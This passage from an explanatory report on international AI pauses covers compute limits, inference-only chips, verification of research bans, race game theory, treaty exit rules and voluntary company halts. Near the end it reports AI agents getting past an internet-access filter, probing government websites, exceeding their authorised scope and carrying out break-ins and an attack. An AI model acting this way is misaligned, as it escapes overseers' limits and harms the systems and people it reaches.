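| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | All reported experiments for the Transformer (4 × 10¹⁹) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³), Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴), GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because methods will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect. *AI breakout time* adds that existing models help researchers build the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model goes faster than the fifth before it. A higher limit would therefore give governments less time to react when somebody breaks it.

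People could keep using the models they already have. But anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and less access once tamper-resistant chips were available.

The limit of 16 works better for the ban than for the approval rule. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out many runs that need approval without getting it.

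Better methods would also weaken the ban. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so to keep the same protection, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after a year, two after two years and less than one after three. They don't want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that it's possible. This is the main reason they want to restrict research too. They also worry about sudden advances like the Transformer, and about other approaches to AI that might need far less compute from the start.

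In the monitored range, developers could use only methods from an approved list. The draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Running existing models would need no approval because the drafters believed none was catastrophically dangerous. That view was easier to defend in November 2025 than after the attack on Hugging Face eight months later. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that authorities may need to restrict running models as well as training them, depending on the risks. Barnett warns that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, which might be prohibitively difficult.

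Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement, as past arms control treaties did.

### Inspectors and compute accounts

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for special chips. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each frontier company, with broad physical access and permission to read its messages and work logs. This would catch a company that tried to run a forbidden project with its ordinary staff, because hundreds of people can hardly build a frontier model without writing to one another. The inspectors would not find a project in a building they didn't know about.

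A less intrusive check is to have companies report how they use their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how much goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. He argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI development needs such reports, even one that only delays the internal use of new models, because a company could break almost any rule on compute if nobody monitored its compute use.

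Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. They judge their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, but claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size may be small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but it is too large to verify a complete halt if the 6% refers to all of a company's compute. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could then hide the use of 60,000.

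### The hardwired pause

Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips, and accept that a country that abandoned the agreement could start training quickly. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" intended to remove this danger. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run finished models but are impractical for training.

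An inference-only chip can run a model but restricts the operations that only training needs, which are working backwards from each error to correct the weights and then storing the new ones. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds one approved model's weights into the circuits, so the owner can't replace them. Such chips already exist. Few companies want a chip that becomes outdated when the next model appears, but a pause would make these chips a much better investment.

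The new chips would take time to arrive. Meanwhile, governments would register the old ones, verify that nobody was training AI models on them and gradually retire them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest keeping some of the old chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research (*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, published in English by Mint).

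The three Berkeley professors, who helped to write the working paper, think the pause could last a decade or more. They argue that a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model that autumn, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheat would have to convince the world the whole time that the chips were being used to serve customers. Smuggling equipment for a chip factory would be no easier, because one ASML machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

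The professors say that the decade depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, and this may be the weakest part of the estimate. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, so suppose that a run well beyond Astra needs the equivalent of a million. The time until it needs only 10,000, the number that a cheat might be able to hide, is:

years = ln(1,000,000 / 10,000) / ln a

If efficiency triples every year, it improves 100-fold in about 4.2 years. If it grows 1.9-fold a year, Forethought's estimate for research with fixed compute, the same improvement takes about 7.2 years. It takes at least a decade only if yearly growth stays below about 1.6-fold.

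The plan can still work with a higher figure if it retires the old chips, because cheats would then have few left to hide. Researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, which should slow the search for better methods. So the decade is possible, but only if governments find nearly all the existing chips within the first few years. The professors say that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. They add that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists, since no newcomer could train a rival.

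Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, criticises the wider approach that includes the hardwired pause. She supports work on proving that chips run only permitted models, for example by recomputing a sample of their results, but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Governments with tools only for checking which models chips run could agree to stop training but not to slow it down. The hardwired pause has this problem in an extreme form, because factories would have to change what they make before anybody could resume training at scale.

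### Twenty-eight ways to check research

A model running on inference-only chips could still generate new methods, and some old chips would remain for testing them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks for ways to detect restricted research but deliberately leaves open exactly which work an agreement should prohibit.

Roughly half of the methods Barnett catalogued took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. He sorted 28 mechanisms by what they target:

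| Target | Number | Example | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers | Rewards for reporting financial fraud |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors | Inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Registered chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods | Detection of cryptocurrency mining by cloud providers |
| Spread of AI models, methods and data | 3 | Secrecy for methods and data | Classification of nuclear weapons designs |

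**Whistleblower rewards.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. If the same rule applied to AI, an engineer whose report led to a $500 million fine would receive at least $50 million. A government wouldn't fine its own secret project, so Scher also suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family.

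Large projects are much more likely than small ones to be exposed by a participant. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 participants and about 10% with ten. A careful government would lower these chances by choosing people less likely to talk and keeping their families where it could retaliate against them.

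**Resident auditors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under an agreement, auditors would similarly work inside companies such as OpenAI, which could keep selling existing models but not develop better ones. Amodei has promised a voluntary version at Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops for outside evaluators, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wants American law to require such evaluators. They would check a company's safety practices, whereas treaty auditors would look for prohibited work and report to other countries.

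A few auditors can't read all the code that a large company writes. Scher would have an AI system screen it and report only suspected violations, which would also protect the company's secrets. Auditors would have to make sure that all the code reached the screening system and that nobody had tricked it.

A secret team might develop a better training method on a few hidden chips but need a large data centre to benefit from it. If all large data centres are registered, the team has to submit its training code to use one, and reviewers can compare that code with methods known before the ban. An unexplained new method would be evidence of restricted research somewhere. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, although it can't catch a team that also has a large secret data centre.

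Other checks in this group are meant to detect the experiments themselves from signs such as how much power the chips draw. They work well only if the line between permitted and prohibited work is simple. It is feasible to distinguish training a model from running one, but an experiment on a prohibited method may look just like one on a permitted method.

**Limits on spreading methods.** American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. Similar rules could keep AI companies from publishing their best methods and data. A secret project would then have only what the open research community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. But an important method may be short enough for an employee to remember and repeat to a rival. Scher relies on secrecy to delay a secret project at the start, but says it cannot rule out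 later progress.

### How many people would have to stop

Scher thinks the relevant researchers probably number in the tens of thousands. The count ranges from thousands, if it covers only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and chip company employee.

He also guesses that a credible ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes 2.1 years would take 21 years at 10% of the earlier effort. Progress would probably slow less, because the researchers who continued might be the most determined and would pick the most promising ideas first.

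AI systems could make a secret project harder to detect. Such a project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, a project with chips and a copy of a capable model might employ ten people instead of several hundred, so whistleblower rewards and interviews would be much less likely to expose it. Copies of a small model could even run on ordinary computers.

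AI research done by AI systems would be easier to inspect in one respect, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an engineer's messages. Scher suggests keeping models from becoming able to do this research at all, for instance by limiting computer code to at most 5% of their training data. That would also make them worse at programming, which many customers pay for. Testers also can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

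### What verification would cost

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The mechanisms he lists include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged one honest person in ten would put 2,000 of 20,000 innocent researchers under suspicion, even if a failed test led only to further investigation.

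If governments keep relying on chip controls after those controls are no longer enough, the burden spreads to ordinary people. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected strongly to altering phones and laptops so that they can't train AI, because he wants to decide what his own computer does. Restrictions on research are partly meant to prevent this by keeping dangerous training beyond what a laptop can do. They put a heavy burden on a few tens of thousands of specialists so that everyone else can avoid a lighter one.

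*AI pause will likely backfire* warns of a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but weaker for those who think it is fifty years away, because on that view the surveillance would start decades before the danger.

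Academic freedom would suffer mainly within AI. Companies and researchers whose work was close to the prohibited research would have to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage in other fields, but those fields often use the same methods as the prohibited research. AdamW, the university invention in Barnett's catalogue, is used to train many kinds of model, so a reviewer could not have approved it for medical images while keeping it from chatbots. It is also hard to predict what research will lead to, as physicists discovered after allowing the neptunium paper to be published.

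Protecting trade and military secrets may be the harder problem for governments. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses this case to argue that each added assurance about AI may expose something valuable, while trying to hide it leaves more doubt.

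The inspections that AI Frontiers proposes could conflict sharply with Scher's secrecy rules. A Chinese inspector who could read OpenAI's internal messages would be well placed to confirm that the company had stopped, but would also learn the methods those rules are supposed to contain.

### What each check can do alone

Of the three kinds of control, those on chips depend least on the other two. Governments could register chips and place inspectors in the largest data centres without restricting research, and that would probably be enough for a halt of six months or a year. Training methods would improve by a factor of about three in that time, but a frontier training run would still need far more than 10,000 chips.

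A limit on training runs is of little use without a registry of data centres, because inspectors can't check a run in a data centre nobody has declared. Capability tests are a weak substitute. An unexplained improvement in a company's models would suggest that somebody had broken the rules, but people running a secret project wouldn't submit their models for testing.

Restrictions on research are the least able to work alone. If large clusters remained unmonitored, a single leaked method could be used on any of them, and a government training in secret could still make its models more capable by making them larger. A decade-long halt would probably still need research restrictions. They also need to start early more than the other checks do, because whistleblowers and interviews work best while secret projects still need many people.

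## Whether rivals would stop together, and how a halt would end

Even if inspectors can tell a government whether its rival has stopped training frontier models, each government still has to want to stop. Game theory is a way to work out what each side should do, given what it expects the other to do. In the simplest model of the AI race, the United States and China each choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race. Each outcome has a payoff for each country, a number for how much that country values the outcome, taking survival, prosperity and power together.

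### Two versions of the race

Suppose each country gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that pauses while its rival races gets 0. That leaves the payoff for racing alone. In the first version it is 4:

| Country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A country gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each country would do better by breaking it.

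In the second version, racing alone pays 2:

| Country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Now the best choice depends on the rival. If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing pays 3p on average and racing pays 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is better when:

3p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/2

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. If both countries pause or both race, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable.

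Much of the dispute over a pause is about whether that number is 4 or 2. If it is 4, an agreement needs penalties that make cheating unprofitable, but if it is 2, each country only needs good reason to believe the other is keeping its word.

### What racing alone is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing to AGI in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing think that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, militarily if necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would bring complete domination, and add that rivals who expected it to might start a war to prevent it. They think racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but that no opponent is certain to. Corin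 Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a trust dilemma, because the winner could lose control of what it has built.

How large does that danger have to be? A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple answer. Let q be the probability that a country that builds superintelligence loses control of it. Let W be the value of winning and D the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against a world where nobody builds it. Racing against a rival that has paused is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than pausing when:

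q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. The threshold is 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to China, which supporters of racing talk about most. But that does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that two racing countries have equal chances of winning. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, a country that puts the risk of one at 11% should pause only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will. At a risk of 20%, it would need to be only 44% sure. A race that has barely become an assurance game would therefore still be very hard to stop.

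One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning more than the post assumes, because superintelligence might save them from dying of old age, a benefit Bostrom tried to calculate. This benefit raises W, so a leader would accept a higher risk before stopping.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which racing improves a country's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its formulas give two thresholds for two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, each country would pause if the other did. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the first threshold falls to about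 0.8.

A joint pause is harder to achieve when one country is ahead of the other. The leader may prefer to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

Other models produce a similar pattern from different assumptions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting there first, though countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any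 moment and create risk when their models get ahead of safety research. The firms only race when the danger is low, could either race or hold back when it is moderate, and have no stable way to keep racing when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The modellers mostly agree on how the game works, but it is unclear what numbers governments would put into it. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more. If governments believed these figures and considered a catastrophe far worse than losing the race, they would be playing the assurance game.

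There is much less evidence about what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing polls, the first AI summit, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order. But President Trump has revoked that order, and a government can sign a statement of concern without giving up any of its lead. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, including Aguirre, who organised the 2023 letter. Supporters of racing point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced in 2025 a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

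The fact that countries are racing can't settle the matter, since joint racing is stable in both tables.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) accepts the pessimistic table and asks whether inspections could still sustain a pause. The answer depends on how long a country has to respond when its rival secretly resumes development, so Gan first examines how a follower catches up.

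A follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower gains five points a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion, so the leader seems to be six months ahead. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. When the gap is down to 15 points, the follower gains only three points a month. The time it needs to catch up is:

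T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. In this example u is 4 and δ is 4/30, so the follower needs about 12 months instead of 6.

Gan assumed that doubling, taking both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which had estimated them by judgement. Gan then calculated that diffusion must supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

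A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the lead then shrinks to almost nothing, leaving the leader no time to react.

The main benefit of stopping together is that the pause can last longer. In Gan's scenario, an all-out race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, a figure chosen for illustration. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for that long would be overtaken. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing the most advanced systems. If the other country carries on and remains dangerous, the risk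 after a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

### When inspections are worth their cost

In Gan's game, each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2, and one that pauses while its rival cheats scores 0.6. Without inspections, both would race.

Inspectors who find cheating in time give the other country a chance to restart, which returns both to the ordinary race. If inspectors make m findings a month on average while a country is cheating, the chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if:

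e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, which gives them a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if caught.

Many governments would want better odds. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, which may cost too much. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on inspections. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month, so countries would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month.

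Gan calls a pause supportable if both countries are willing to accept the burden of inspections that can deter cheating. In the example, this requires a response window of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks even while both countries comply. Gan assumes that both keep adding chips during the pause, so their compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

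| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Within the 0.056 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

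This date depends on many assumptions. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and the payoffs and inspection costs never change. Findings are always true and public, and a country can restart immediately. Gan calculates how quickly the follower could catch up by cheating, but simply assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way:

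| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Added chips also speed up cheating by the leader | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
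| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The payoffs also assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whereas Gan's own scenario puts it at 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so inspections could not deter cheating. The pause could be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

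Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the scenario, even a follower that cheated from the first day would reach the final milestone after the leader, which would restart on schedule. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

The number 18.9 deserves little weight, but the reason for the deadline is more solid. The window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped the growth in chips, as the hardwired pause would, could keep the window from shrinking further.

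The clock also depends on the first table being right. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races alone. If that were 35%, the payoff from successful cheating would be 2.45, slightly less than from pausing together, so neither country would have a reason to cheat even as the window shrank. Inspections would no longer be needed as a deterrent, but they would still be useful for reassurance.

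### What would end a halt

Governments have to decide what a halt is meant to achieve before they can tell when it has succeeded. One government might sign because it fears losing control of AI, another because it fears engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. A breakthrough in alignment might satisfy the first government but not one worried about unemployment.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets a goal that would end the treaty once reached. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave before the treaty's goal is met.

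Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training compute. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the limit, and meeting a termination condition would end the agreement permanently. Finke grades conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. The middle columns below give two of those grades, and the last column shows who would probably get their way if the safety evidence were disputed.

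| What allows the limit to rise | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Who prevails in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, unless all parties consent | Medium | High | The most cautious government |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Whoever the voting rule on extensions favours |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Whoever counts the incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Any country whose participation is required |
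| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Whoever judges the progress |
| A condition agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | The governments that negotiate it |

An expert council could judge progress in safety, but Finke expects governments to resist giving it the final say. They might weigh unemployment against loss of control differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. The experts would have less power if they were given a narrower task, such as judging whether anyone had built a capable system that resisted every attempt to make it produce harmful output. But Finke doesn't consider any such test enough on its own.

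Finke therefore recommends settling the condition later. The limit would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out what should allow development to continue. The governments would have to approve its proposal. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke puts restrictions before research, because AI moves too fast for governments to wait.

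### If one country leaves early

Many treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't accept that it has legally left. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any one country could end the agreement for everyone by giving notice, and Japan eventually did.

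Finke would allow members to withdraw with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to rival them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. It has no end date, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the others make sure it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. In effect, the country gives up its AI infrastructure. The drafters also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the treaty.

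Which of these designs works better depends on the countries' payoffs. In an assurance game, a country stays because it prefers the joint pause, so an easy exit does little harm and may persuade a hesitant government to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, an easy exit gives each country a legal way to abandon the pause, as it already wanted to. But governments that expect to change their minds may refuse to sign a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

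Open withdrawal is less dangerous than cheating because the other side can respond during the notice period as well as the catch-up time. Two years into Gan's example, four months' notice would give the leader nearly ten months to respond instead of 5.7.

### When the safety evidence is disputed

Suppose that in the fifth year of a halt, researchers announce a method for detecting when a model is hiding its intentions. It has worked on every model below the limit. One government now puts the risk of resuming at 2%, but the other puts it at 15% because nobody knows whether the method works on more capable models, and the agreement forbids training one to find out.

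A rule based on incidents would favour resuming, since the permitted models have behaved well, but the disagreement is about models that don't exist yet. An expert council might split the same way as the governments, and the losing side could withdraw.

Under Finke's plan, the optimistic government could end the halt by refusing both a strict condition and an extension. Under the treaty without an end date, the halt would continue if the cautious government refused to change anything. The people who draft the default would in effect decide the dispute years before the evidence exists.

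The LessWrong formula shows how such a dispute could break a stable agreement. Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. Each would then race while its rival paused if it put the risk of catastrophe below 10%. The optimistic government now puts the risk below that threshold, so it wants to race even if its rival keeps pausing. The cautious one would still prefer that both pause, but it expects its rival to race, so it should race too. Even the optimistic government would be better off if both paused than if both raced.

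For the optimistic government, the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma again. A halt that had relied on trust would now need inspections good enough to deter the government from cheating, and consequences for withdrawal serious enough to stop it from leaving openly.

Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, could help settle the dispute. The governments could allow one jointly inspected training run slightly above the old limit and test the disputed method on the resulting model. If the method failed, the optimistic government might agree to wait. Success would be harder to interpret, because a method that works on a slightly stronger model may still fail on a much stronger one. The cautious government would also have to accept the risks of making the first such model, including theft.

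## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

A company can stop its own training run the day it decides to, while governments would need years to negotiate a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and their chief executives now say the whole industry should slow down.

The value of voluntary restraint to others depends on what the company has done. A company that halts after an incident is dealing with a fault it has already found, while one that delays a project as a precaution gives up time before anything has gone wrong. A promise to stop under stated conditions requires nothing of the company until those conditions arise, and it may change its mind before then. Supporting a law also requires little, but the law would bind rivals too and be harder to take back than a promise.

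### A promise withdrawn

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

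There is a case for the change, since a company without a lead gains very little time by stopping alone. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when none has a clear lead, so the promise now lapses when the public would most want it kept. Rivals could never have relied on it much, because Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Whether the company stops therefore depends on its own opinion. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also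 rest on conditions that each company defines for itself.

### Halts after something went wrong

OpenAI's first halts followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next model, and slowed its wider development work. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later.

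On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a series of summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

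Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models during testing. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning exercises.

These halts were probably expensive for the companies, but they only stop a company from continuing with a fault it knows about. OpenAI had taken weeks to understand what its agents' message board meant. Its second halt came less than a month after the first ended. Perhaps two weeks was too short to fix the underlying problem, or perhaps stricter monitoring caught something that OpenAI would have missed in the spring.

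### Six weeks without an incident

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one in that attack, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

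Amodei thinks the pause requested in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do show these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, that means using the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing.

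Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next flagship model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, no incident prompted the delay, and the company will wait longer if its safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters, where their weights are harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the delay.

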